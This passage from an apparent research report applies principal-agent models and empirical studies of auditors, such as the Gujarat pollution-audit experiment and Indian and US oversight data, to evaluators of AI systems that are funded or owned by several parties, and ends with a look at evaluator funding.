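which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody checks is

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

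If a check costs the owner who does it 2 and gives every owner a gain of 3, a single owner always checks. The probability that nobody checks is 44% with two owners and 54% with three, and it approaches 67% as the number of owners grows. With three owners, two or all three pay for the same check about 9% of the time. Their combined net gain averages 3, compared with 7 if exactly one of them always checked.

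Gailmard excludes this confusion by assuming that the committees find the efficient arrangement whenever one is stable, so the shortage of audits in his model does not come from poor coordination. In the example with a cost of 4, nobody would audit even if the owners decided one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones had done.

A private benefit can solve the problem. Gailmard allows an auditing committee to gain something that the other committee does not share, such as press coverage for exposing waste. If using the evaluator's test logs to price its other policies were worth 1.5 to the insurer, it would pay 4 for the check. The other two owners would then get their information free, but probably on the questions that matter for insurance.

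### When better audits leave the owners worse off

In Gailmard's model, the principals audit too little over a wider range of costs when audits are better or when the principals care more about oversight. A better audit is worth more to both committees, but the committee that buys it ignores the other's gain.

Better audits can reduce the principals' total gain. Suppose two owners each gain 10 if at least one audit succeeds, and each audit costs 2. The audits succeed or fail independently.

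| Chance that an audit succeeds | Value of the second audit to its buyer | Audits bought | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.10 | 2 | 14.20 |
| 75% | 1.88 | 1 | 13.00 |
| 81% | 1.54 | 1 | 14.20 |

A second audit helps only when the first one fails. At a success rate of 70%, the second audit is worth slightly more to an owner than it costs, so both owners buy one. At 75%, an owner that expects the other to audit doesn't buy one, so the improvement in audits lowers the owners' combined net gain by 1.2. A merged owner would buy both audits at 75%, for a net gain of 14.75.

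This happens only at some audit costs. The drop is sudden partly because the model assumes that an owner buys a whole audit or none, and owners who could buy slightly less of one would probably adjust more gradually. The result is still a good reason not to judge oversight by the quality of each audit alone.

### When owners check too much

Joint owners can also have the opposite problem. *Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005) models two financiers who each supply half the money for a project. Only the manager sees the profit. Each financier can demand a payment and monitor the manager. Monitoring recovers part of the profit, which the financiers share equally. The model fits a deployment operator that collects fees from users better than it fits an evaluator, which usually has little profit to hide.

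If the two financiers merged, they would monitor until one more unit of monitoring cost as much as it saved. For example, if one more unit would save them 6 that the operator would otherwise keep by understating its profit, they would stop when that unit cost 6.

Now suppose the two owners share a monitor and split its bill, but each still sets its own payment from the operator. They will buy monitoring until the next unit costs 12, because each pays only half. Each owner still counts the full benefit of monitoring, even though they share the recovered money equally. This is because an owner can get the operator to accept more monitoring only by demanding a lower payment, and when the owners contract separately, the other owner ends up bearing half of that reduction. In equilibrium, this exactly offsets the half of the recovered money that goes to the other owner, leaving only the incentive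 to order monitoring at the other's expense.

Profit is fixed in this model, so monitoring only redistributes money. The extra monitoring is a pure loss, and it leaves both owners and the operator worse off than if the owners had merged. Khalil and colleagues conclude that owners who share a monitor should limit their side deals with the contractor. Their example is a syndicated loan, in which several banks lend together and a lead manager keeps each bank from making its own arrangement with the borrower.

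The excess monitoring disappears if each owner does its own monitoring and cannot verify the other's. If one owner then monitors more, the other increases its monitoring only a little instead of matching it. Every equilibrium of this version has less monitoring than the version with a shared monitor, and some have less than a merged owner would choose. The owners don't monitor high profits and instead take a flat payment, as a lender does.

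In Gailmard's model, owners audit too little because each must bear the whole cost of its own audit. In Khalil and colleagues' model, an owner that has its own deal with the contractor audits too much, because it can order more from a shared monitor and pass on half the bill. If the three owners of the evaluator set up a joint audit office, they should expect to argue about its budget for this reason.

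### Two regulators and a firm that helps itself

In a third model, coordination between the regulators can do harm. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, studied two regulators that pay for a project. The firm can work to cut the project's cost, or it can inflate the cost and pocket the difference, for example by buying supplies at high prices from a company that its manager owns. The regulators can set a target for the total cost, and they can monitor the firm to recover the money it took.

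The regulators' monitoring efforts reinforce each other. In the paper's worked example, the amount of monitoring is the product of the two regulators' efforts, so neither effort has any effect without the other. Something similar could happen if one regulator of an AI operator could see the server logs and another could see the accounts, since spotting a false bill might take both. The example's formulas use a single number for how much the firm gains from knowing its own costs. The results below are for a value of 0.3.

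| Arrangement | Monitoring | Effort to cut costs | Self-dealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Two that coordinate everything | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Two that coordinate only monitoring | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Two that coordinate nothing | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.15 |

Self-dealing is highest when regulators coordinate only their monitoring, higher even than under a single regulator that cannot monitor. These regulators monitor twice as much as regulators that coordinate everything, but because they set their payments separately, they also accept a higher total cost. The higher cost target gives the firm more room for self-dealing than the extra monitoring removes.

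If the regulators also stop coordinating their monitoring, the cost target stays the same and monitoring rises, the opposite of free riding. Monitoring makes self-dealing less attractive, so it becomes cheaper to get honest work from the firm, which gives each regulator an extra reason to monitor. Caro Burnett and Carrasco attribute the difference from Khalil and colleagues' result to two assumptions in their own model, that the regulators' efforts reinforce each other rather than overlap and that the regulators can set cost targets. If two regulators read the same logs and have no control over costs, free riding is more likely.

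The figures come from one set of formulas chosen for convenience, so the ranking may not hold under others. The example also has an equilibrium in which neither regulator monitors, because each expects the other to do nothing, which would make its own effort useless. Still, an agreement to share inspectors could make the outcome worse if the regulators continue to negotiate separately over everything else.

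### Disagreement gives the contractor room

Oversight only matters if the owners can act on what they find. Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, modelled an agency whose principals in the US government want different policies. The agency can keep any policy that its principals cannot agree to overturn, so the more their preferences differ, the more freedom it has. This is true even if the agency hides nothing and its principals audit it carefully.

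Suppose the evaluator's three owners disagree about how much of its findings to publish, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything). The developer wants 2, the insurer 5 and the public body 9, and each prefers levels closer to its own favourite. The evaluator chooses a level, which the owners can then vote to change. As before, the developer holds 50% of the votes, the insurer 30% and the public body 20%.

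If all three owners must agree to reverse the evaluator, any level from 2 to 9 is safe from reversal, because every change would move the result further from what at least one of them wants. If the evaluator published at 1, the owners could agree to reverse it, since all three would prefer 2.

If the owners vote by share and a change needs 60%, only levels from 2 to 5 are safe. The developer and the insurer together hold 80%, so they would lower any level above 5 to 5. The insurer and the public body together hold only 50%, so they cannot raise a level of 3. If each owner has one vote and a majority decides, only 5 is safe, because the developer and the insurer would lower any higher level, and the insurer and the public body would raise any lower one.

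| Voting rule | Levels safe from reversal | An evaluator that wants 8 chooses | An evaluator that wants 3 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2 to 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 60% by share | 2 to 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Majority by head | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 75% leaves the safe range at 2 to 5, but above 80% the rule becomes unanimity and the range more than doubles. The owners' aims can matter as much as the rule. If the public body came to want 6 instead of 9, the safe range under unanimity would shrink to between 2 and 6, and the evaluator would lose nearly half its freedom without any change in its contract.

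The example leaves out the fact that nobody can unpublish a report. If the evaluator publishes at 3, a majority can order it to release more, but if it publishes at 9, the findings stay public even if the owners dismiss it. The upper ends of these ranges therefore hold only if the owners see the draft and can act on it before publication. The model suits a deployment operator better, because its owners can order it to undo most of its decisions about who may use a system and how.

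The ranges also assume that the owners disagree about only one issue. Suppose they also differ over how long to wait before publishing, so that their three favourite combinations do not fall on a straight line. Under a majority by head, no combination is safe from being outvoted, because two owners can always find a change that suits them both. Under the 60% rule, the only safe combination is the developer's favourite, because every winning vote needs the developer, and at any other combination it can make a deal with one of the others that both prefer. Holding half the votes can therefore give the developer much more power when there are two issues to trade than when there is one.

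A second principal with different aims can also be good for the first. *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* (Wiseman 2009) models the US Congress delegating a decision to an agency whose rules the President can review. To avoid presidential interference, the agency may propose a policy that Congress prefers to the one the agency would have chosen without review. Suppose that, on the publication scale, the insurer's favourite is 5, the developer's is 2, and the evaluator's is 10, which means publishing everything. The insurer delegates to the evaluator, but the developer can intervene to impose 2. If intervening is as bad for the developer as accepting a result 4 points from its favourite, it will accept anything up to 6. The evaluator therefore chooses 6 instead of 10, which leaves the insurer much better off than if the developer had no power to intervene.

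### What a contract can fix in advance

Owners can also limit a contractor's discretion before the work begins by listing the decisions it may take. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this kind of limit in 1984. In his theory, the contractor knows more than the principal about which decision is right, but their preferences differ. The principal does not pay for particular decisions but can rule some of them out.

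Suppose the evaluator has a single owner, and the right amount to publish is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Only the evaluator knows the right amount, and it always wants to publish 2 more than that. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between the amount published and the right amount. The owner's best contract lets the evaluator publish any amount up to 8. The evaluator hits this limit when the right amount is between 6 and 10, so 8 is correct on average in those cases.

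The owner's average loss is 2.9 with the limit, 3.5 if the evaluator can choose freely, and 8.3 if the owner fixes the amount at 5 in advance. Most of the benefit comes from letting the evaluator use what it knows, and the limit adds a modest improvement. In this example, the best limit is 10 minus the evaluator's bias, for any bias up to 5. At a bias of 5, the limit is 5 and the evaluator always reaches it, so it has no discretion left. With a larger bias, the owner can do no better than to fix the amount at 5.

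Each owner would set the range differently. A developer that wants less publication than the others would ask for a lower limit. But the owners agree on the range before they know what the evaluator will find, which may be easier than agreeing about a finding that already embarrasses one of them.

A permitted range is only useful if the contractor respects it. In his doctoral thesis, *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making*, Gailmard (2002) found that government bureaus may want limits on their authority to be hard to evade, while legislatures may want evasion to be easy. The bureaus' preference is easier to understand, because a legislature that cannot rely on the limits may build its own expertise and delegate less. An evaluator may likewise get more work if its contract contains limits that it clearly cannot evade.

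No list of permitted decisions covers everything, so somebody must hold the residual control rights. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that owning an asset means holding these rights. They matter even before a dispute arises, because they affect who is willing to invest. Suppose the evaluator could build a testing tool for 5, and the tool would create 8 in value if the evaluator and the developer used it together. The contract does not mention the tool, so the two will have to bargain over it once it is built, and they split any gain from agreeing equally.

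If the developer has the right to decide how the evaluator may use the tool, the evaluator can earn nothing from it without the developer's agreement, so it gets half of the tool's value of 8. That share of 4 is less than the cost of building the tool, so the evaluator doesn't build it. If the evaluator holds the right and could earn 6 by using the tool elsewhere, it gets the 6 plus half of the remaining 2. The total of 7 is more than the cost, so it builds the tool. If three owners could each veto the tool's use and the value were split equally four ways, the evaluator would get only 2.

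The evaluator should not necessarily hold every residual right, because the developer may also need to invest, for example in a secure way for outsiders to examine its models. The developer will hesitate to do so if the evaluator could later use that access however it liked. Grossman and Hart's argument favours giving control to the party whose investment matters more. This is an incomplete guide for safety testing, because the right to act on an unexpected danger also affects people who are not party to the contract.

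In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A board with the right to change a test plan will usually approve the plan as proposed if no member has studied the alternatives. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and having more than one superior. Overload and urgency are probably common in the weeks before a product launch.

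Free riding is one reason several superiors would have this effect. In the earlier example, a check costs 2 and is worth 3 to each owner. Suppose the owners overrule the evaluator's recommendation whenever one of them has checked. A single owner always checks, so the evaluator decides nothing. With three owners who check at random, the evaluator's recommendation stands 54% of the time, although its contract gives it no additional authority.

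Owners who check less than they should may get better ideas from their evaluator. Aghion and Tirole found that more real authority encourages a subordinate to take the initiative, but leaves the superior with less control. Suppose the evaluator could develop a better test plan at a cost of 5, and would gain 10 from seeing it adopted. With two owners, the plan would stand 44% of the time, so the expected gain of 4.4 would not cover the cost. With three owners, the expected gain would be 5.4, so the evaluator would develop the plan. Gailmard's model leaves out this benefit because it has a single fixed project.

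### Predictions

Records and experiments could contradict each of these predictions from the models of payment and oversight:

1. Owners who contract with the same contractor separately reward its effort less than a single owner would, especially where results depend heavily on luck.
2. Owners who bargain separately over a report tend to push for full release or for silence. Owners who negotiate together agree on a partial release more often.
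3. A principal that can grant something valuable at little cost to itself, such as access to a model, has more influence than its share of the funding would suggest.
4. Where each owner pays for its own checks and all of them learn the results, additional owners lead to fewer checks, even if they all want the same thing. Most of the checks come from owners with a private use for the results.
5. Owners who split the cost of a shared monitor, but each have their own deal with the contractor, monitor more than a single owner would.
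6. A contractor follows its own preferences more closely when its owners are further apart or need broader agreement to overrule it.
7. A contractor invests less in its own tools when its owners hold the right to decide how it may use them, and less still when each owner has a veto.

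## Experiments and statistical comparisons of one overseer and several

The best evidence on these predictions comes from outside AI, in studies of pollution auditors and village officials in India, American federal agencies, and people who played auditors in experiments. Some studies changed who chose and paid the contractor, and others compared contractors with different numbers of overseers. One reform stopped factories from choosing their own auditors and made several other changes, which together made the auditors' reports far more accurate. Officials who answered to several politicians did somewhat worse than those who answered to one. Evidence on owners who share a company and its budget is harder to interpret, because these owners usually chose to share.

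### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to choose and pay an outside firm to audit them each year. The auditor visits in three seasons, samples the factory's air emissions and waste water, and sends a report to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can decertify an auditor that files false reports, and it can fine a polluting factory, close it or cut off its electricity. The auditor therefore answers to a factory that wants a clean report and a regulator that needs an accurate one, much like a safety evaluator that a developer hires and a government relies on.

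Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system had largely broken down. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The regulator did not trust the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

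With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a reform on all 473 factories eligible for such audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

The new rules made four changes. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

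Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. These auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but 59% were above it in the colleges' readings. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
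|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, from auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, from back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how far auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The auditors' errors were heavily skewed in the factories' favour, whereas the small differences expected between an honest auditor's reading and one that a college took ten days later would go in both directions.

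To check whether the new rules had simply attracted more honest firms, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time, as 15 of the 34 firms did in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The researchers also compared each firm's readings with the back-checks. On that measure, the gain in accuracy was about a quarter smaller than in the main comparison and no longer statistically significant, but far fewer readings had a matching back-check.

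About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the factories' pollution. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

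The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because only the worst polluters cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports therefore changed what factories did mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. An accurate report on an AI system may likewise change little if no regulator, insurer or customer would act on it.

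The experiment covered two years and mostly textile plants, and the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Its audits were also easier to check than AI tests often are, because a second team can measure the actual amount of soot leaving a chimney. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test on the same version of a model, but it cannot so easily tell whether the first evaluator looked for the right dangers.

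Most importantly, the experiment did not vary the number of principals. The auditor answered to a factory and a regulator under both sets of rules, but the new rules took away the factory's means of rewarding a false report. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of which principal controls the auditor's incentives than about the effect of the number of principals.

### Choosing, paying and checking

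The experiment made all four changes at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test them separately, and they argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent its readings if there were no back-checks. Auditors known for leniency would still win customers without random assignment. An auditor assigned by a central body cannot do the work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling.

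There is some indirect evidence. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to reports under the old rules. The timing was not random, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have contributed. There are also tentative signs that auditors at factories under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise back-check.

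Evidence from elsewhere suggests that higher pay needs monitoring to reduce corruption. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2003 study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, which found that higher wages did so only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* reports a later experiment on audits of whether suppliers behave responsibly. Participants had money at stake, and the experiment separated the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying it. Auditors whom the supplier both chose and paid were more lenient, especially when the information they saw suggested poor practices. Auditors whom the supplier paid but did not choose were no more lenient than others.

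The experiment also tested why the chosen auditors were lenient. They were no more likely to believe that the supplier behaved well, so they had not persuaded themselves that it did. They seem to have been returning the favour of being chosen. The payment models omit this motive. If gratitude alone makes an auditor lenient, a developer could influence an evaluator just by picking it, even if neither expects to work with the other again.

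Payment by the audited party may still be harmful, because outside an experiment the party that pays usually also decides whom to hire next year. A 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier argument that renewal gives an evaluator an incentive even when its fee is fixed.

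The people who rely on an audit report can also be given the power to choose the auditor. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, ran experimental markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor. Auditors violated their independence in a significantly smaller proportion of audits when investors had this power. Further analysis suggests that fewer violations also raised the total gains from trade, rather than only shifting gains from managers to investors.

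Experimental markets let researchers measure violations directly. But Mayhew and Pike compared selection by managers with selection by investors, and did not compare one investor with several who disagree. Investors mostly want accurate accounts, while an evaluator's owners may want quite different things. Moving the choice from a developer to a committee of owners might just move the dispute into the committee.

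Together, these studies suggest that who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays the fee. If so, pooling evaluators' funding will do more for honest reporting if the pool also chooses the evaluator. A developer that paid through a fund but still chose its own evaluator would keep most of its influence.

### Village officials with one politician or several

The closest test of whether the number of overseers matters comes from India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, which pays villagers for public work. In practice, a block development officer often runs the scheme within an area called a block. Block borders do not match those of electoral constituencies, so some officers answer to one politician and others to two or more.

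Gulzar and Pasquale (2017), in *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development*, studied a natural experiment in which geography, not the researchers, determined whether an officer answered to one politician or several. Their data cover 465,214 villages in 5,460 blocks, of which 2,076 were split between politicians. They mainly compared villages within the same constituency. A politician might represent all of one block and half of another, for example, so this comparison holds the politician constant and varies whether the officer also answers to other politicians. They also compared villages close to the border between split and unsplit blocks, where conditions should be similar.

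The programme worked about 10% better where the officer answered to a single politician. One version of the analysis treats each part of a block within one constituency as a single observation. In that version, blocks split between constituencies provided roughly 11% fewer days of work and employed about 10% fewer people.

To check whether split blocks are simply harder to run, Gulzar and Pasquale compared them with unsplit blocks on 14 census measures, including education, roads and irrigation. Near the borders, none of the measures differed clearly. In the wider comparison, villages in split blocks scored higher on population and non-farm employment, but only by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is probably far too little to explain a 10% gap.

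Good officers might also avoid split blocks, though transfer records from the state of Kerala show no sign of this. Split blocks made up 73% of the blocks in the records and were the destination in about 72% of the transfers that officers wanted. The sample has only 65 officers, and other states may differ.

The estimate is also limited because the researchers had to link several official datasets by village names with inconsistent spellings. They matched about 74% of India's villages, and the blocks they could not match had noticeably different populations. The estimate therefore applies to most of rural India but not necessarily all of it.

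The study measures how much work the programme provided, not how closely politicians monitored it. Gulzar and Pasquale describe two opposing effects of adding a politician. The added politician does some monitoring, but each politician gets less of the credit and is more tempted to free ride. The 10% gap is the net result of these two effects. It could occur even if total monitoring rose, because an officer who answers to several politicians may receive conflicting instructions.

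The gap shrank where politicians could claim credit for improvements, which favours the explanation based on weak incentives. Credit is a private benefit, and in Gailmard's model such benefits encourage checking. More opportunity to take credit would not obviously make conflicting instructions less of a problem.

The effect is small compared with the earlier payment example, where going from one owner to two would cut the contractor's effort by a third. For the cut to be 10%, rcv, the combined measure of noise, effort costs and dislike of risk, would have to be about 0.125 instead of 1. The comparison is loose, though, because politicians do not pay officers by results. Much of the programme would also presumably go ahead even under an idle officer, so the officers' effort may have dropped by more than 10%.

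Politicians who share an officer also differ from owners who share an evaluator. Each politician cares mainly about the villages in one constituency, and an officer can serve one politician's villages while neglecting another's. Owners of an evaluator usually receive the same report, so they have a stronger common interest in its quality but also more opportunity to free ride on each other's checks.

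### Congressional committees and the President

After the attacks of September 2001, an official commission urged the US Congress to give a single committee in each chamber responsibility for overseeing homeland security, but 108 committees and subcommittees ended up overseeing the Department of Homeland Security. Having more committees might give Congress more control, because each can look for different failings, or less, because they must agree on a response while the President can act alone.

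In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin surveyed federal executives, who receive the overseers' instructions. They approached 6,690 executives about the years 2007 and 2008, and 2,225 of them, from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least some of the questions. Respondents rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees each had over their agency's policy decisions, and estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency, choosing from bands such as "1–2" and "3–4".

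In a comparison of 95 agencies, each step up to the next band in the number of congressional committees was associated with a 0.22-point increase in the White House's influence relative to the committees, or nearly a third of a standard deviation. Over the full range, from no committees to nine or more, the increase is about one point. That is roughly the difference between an agency where both branches have "a good bit" of influence and one where the White House has "a good bit" but Congress has only "some".

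The number of committees may not be the cause, because an agency with many complicated tasks could both attract more committees and be harder for Congress to control. Clinton and colleagues controlled for how many policy areas each agency covered, whether it handled the President's priorities, and how liberal or conservative it was. The relationship between the number of committees and congressional control remained, and neither the number of policy areas nor the President's priorities had a clear effect of its own.

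The researchers also compared executives within the same agency, which controls for anything those executives share. Each step up in the number of committees went with an increase of only 0.07, a third of the estimate across agencies. Some of the difference between agencies may therefore come from unmeasured features. But executives can only guess how many committees are involved, and errors in their guesses would also make the estimate smaller.

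Committees might instead have become involved with an agency because the President was taking control of it, which would reverse the cause and effect. Clinton and colleagues found little sign of this. Executives who saw White House involvement growing did not report oversight by more committees, and congressional rules largely fix which committees have jurisdiction in the short run.

These findings rely on executives' perceptions during one political period, when a Republican President faced a Democratic Congress. Executives who confused oversight with influence would probably have rated Congress as stronger where more committees oversaw an agency, so this confusion should have hidden the result rather than produced it. More seriously, every agency has at least four committees with authority over it, so the study can compare several overseers with many but can't compare either with a single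 overseer.

The study also tried to find out whether committees lose influence because they disagree or because coordinating is difficult. The researchers could estimate the political positions of the relevant committees for 30 agencies. In 25 cases, the agency's position lay between those of at least two committees, so some committee would probably oppose a move in either direction. A larger number of committees predicted weaker congressional influence, but a wider spread of committee positions did not. Clinton and colleagues treat this result as speculative because there were so few agencies and nearly all of them had both problems.

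For an evaluator, the closest parallel is a developer with a single position while several foundations and public bodies try to agree on theirs. The survey suggests that the developer would gain influence as the number of funders grew. It does not show that the evaluator would become freer, because the executives rated the influence of the President and Congress, not their own agencies' freedom to act.

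### Shared ownership and shared budgets

Politicians and congressional committees can put pressure on the same body without owning it. Municipal companies are better for studying the effects of joint ownership, because several towns often own one company and share its costs. Rune Sørensen studied refuse companies in Norway in 2007, and Paola Garrone, Luca Grilli and Xavier Rousseau studied municipal enterprises in 2013. The main difficulty in studying such companies is that towns choose whether to share one.

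Suppose collecting a household's rubbish costs a city 100 a year, while a small town working alone would pay 120. Several small towns form a joint company and reduce their cost to 105 per household. A simple comparison with the city would make joint ownership appear to add 5 to the cost, although it saved the towns 15 per household.

The bias can also go the other way. Suppose serving more households would have cut the towns' cost to 100, but arguments between the owners added 5. A comparison with small towns that work alone would show only the saving and miss the cost of the arguments. To isolate the effect of having several owners, a researcher would need to compare companies of the same size with similar routes and populations. Even then, towns that choose to share may trust each other more than towns that do not.

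Better evidence could come from changes that the company and its owners did not choose. For example, if a national government merged four municipalities into two, a rubbish collection company that all four had owned would have two owners instead of four but still collect the same rubbish. Researchers could then compare the change in its costs after the merger with the change over the same period at companies whose owners had not merged.

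Selection bias is likely to be at least as serious for AI evaluators. Funders may share an evaluator because the work is too expensive or too controversial for one funder alone. The difficulty of the work could then explain both late reports and quarrels among the owners. An evaluator with a single client may look efficient because its job is easier, or because the client asks only questions whose answers it expects to like.

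Sharing a budget can also encourage overseers to spend more. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Unified versus Divided Political Authority*, cite research by Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen on American local government, which found that dividing authority among separate elected bodies leads to more public spending. Each body draws on the same taxpayers but faces only part of the political backlash from its spending. Joint owners may have a similar incentive if each can ask the evaluator for extra work that the whole group pays for.

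But dividing authority is not always harmful. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita modeled voters who can elect one politician to manage two tasks or a separate politician for each. A single politician makes more effort in total but divides it between the tasks in a way that suits the voters less well. With separate politicians, voters have less information about each one, but they can dismiss a bad one and keep a good one. The Indian and American studies concern overseers whose authority overlaps, so they provide little evidence about owners who split the work, with one checking an operator's security and another its accounts.

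In their literature review, Voorn and colleagues tentatively recommend a different solution for services that several governments share, which is to place a single elected body between the company that delivers the service and the governments that own the company. The governments would settle their differences inside that body, and the company would have one overseer.

Like the go-between in the payment models, this body would stop working if the owners could still approach the company directly. The recommendation comes from a reading of existing research, not from a trial, and Voorn and colleagues point out how little anyone knows about what reduces these problems in practice.

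### How the predictions compare with the evidence

The best-supported prediction is that separate overseers weaken a contractor's incentives. The Indian officials performed worse when they answered to several politicians, and the comparison within constituencies makes it hard to attribute this to the politicians themselves. But none of the studies tested the payment model's prediction that the effect is larger when results depend more on luck, which is the prediction that would matter most for safety testing.

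The prediction that extra owners reduce checking has only indirect support, since the Indian study measured the programme's output and not the politicians' monitoring. The evidence that a private benefit helps is a little better, because the gap shrank where politicians could claim credit. The Gujarat reform avoided the problem by having one project organise the back-checks for everyone, so it cannot show how often a factory, a regulator and an insurer would have checked if each had to pay for its own visits.

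The auditors in Gujarat reported pollution readings that clustered just below the legal limit. The factory got the report of compliance it wanted, and the cautious numbers only made the regulator less likely to notice, but such readings could be mistaken for a compromise between the two. A moderately critical evaluation of an AI system could come about in the same way. To test the prediction on partial reports, a researcher would therefore need to know what the evaluator had actually found, as well as how many reports were full, partial or missing.

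Audited companies seem to influence auditors through the prospect of more work, which fits the prediction about favours that require the giver to give up little, such as access to a model. The exact prediction is still untested, because none of these studies compared a favour that requires the giver to give up little with one of equal value that requires giving up a lot.

Hammond and Knott's model predicts that a contractor has more freedom when its overseers' views are further apart. The American survey does not support this prediction, since the number of committees mattered but the spread of their views did not. However, the survey is a weak test because it covers few agencies and measures the overseers' relative influence rather than the agency's freedom.

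Two predictions have no direct test in the studies covered here. One is that owners who share the cost of a monitor will monitor too much if each also has its own deal with the contractor. The research on local government spending involves a similar temptation, but it concerns public budgets, not monitoring. The other is that a contractor will invest less in its own tools when its owners control how it may use them. To test that, a researcher would need to compare what evaluators or operators build under contracts that assign these rights differently.

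## Funding and appointment records of AI safety evaluators

The studies of auditors suggest that leniency depends more on who chooses an auditor than on who pays it. Public disclosures about AI evaluators cover who pays them much better than who chooses them. Developers run most of the evaluations they publish, and they usually decide which outside evaluators get access. Donors fund some of the best-known nonprofit evaluators. Recent American laws set standards for evaluators but mostly let the developer choose the evaluator.

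### The funders behind the system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the broadest study of evaluator funding. It traced every evaluation in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, to the evaluator and the evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. The average card therefore cites about seven evaluations, of which outsiders did about two.

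The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes disproportionately from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. Some concentration would occur by chance. If five evaluators each drew one funder at random from a list of five, they would all have different funders less than 4% of the time. The researchers therefore compared the actual pattern with random allocation and found significantly more concentration.

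Unlike a developer, a foundation that funds five evaluators does not profit from a lenient report, so concentrated funding isn't necessarily biased. But all five evaluators may neglect risks that the foundation considers unimportant, and they would be in financial trouble if it changed its priorities. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a related worry that evaluators and developers' staff think alike about AI risk because they move in the same professional and social circles.

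The ICML study can only count what developers and evaluators disclose. It misses any outside test that a developer commissions but leaves out of the system card, and any donor whose name the evaluator keeps private. These omissions could bias the 68% in either direction, because developers have reason to mention outside tests, which add credibility, and to omit the ones that went badly. A count of evaluations also gives little idea of their depth, since a card may cite both a two-month investigation and a short benchmark run.

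### Donations, employees' gifts and direct payment

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their AI agents. Its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. It does accept access to their models and a large amount of free usage.

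METR has acknowledged that free usage and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. These are the kind of favours that pose a risk in the payment models, since they are probably worth more to METR than they cost the developer. METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff and that some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

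Transluce, another nonprofit, accepts gifts that METR would refuse. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, although its policy permits them. The policy forbids funding that would give a funder editorial control. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

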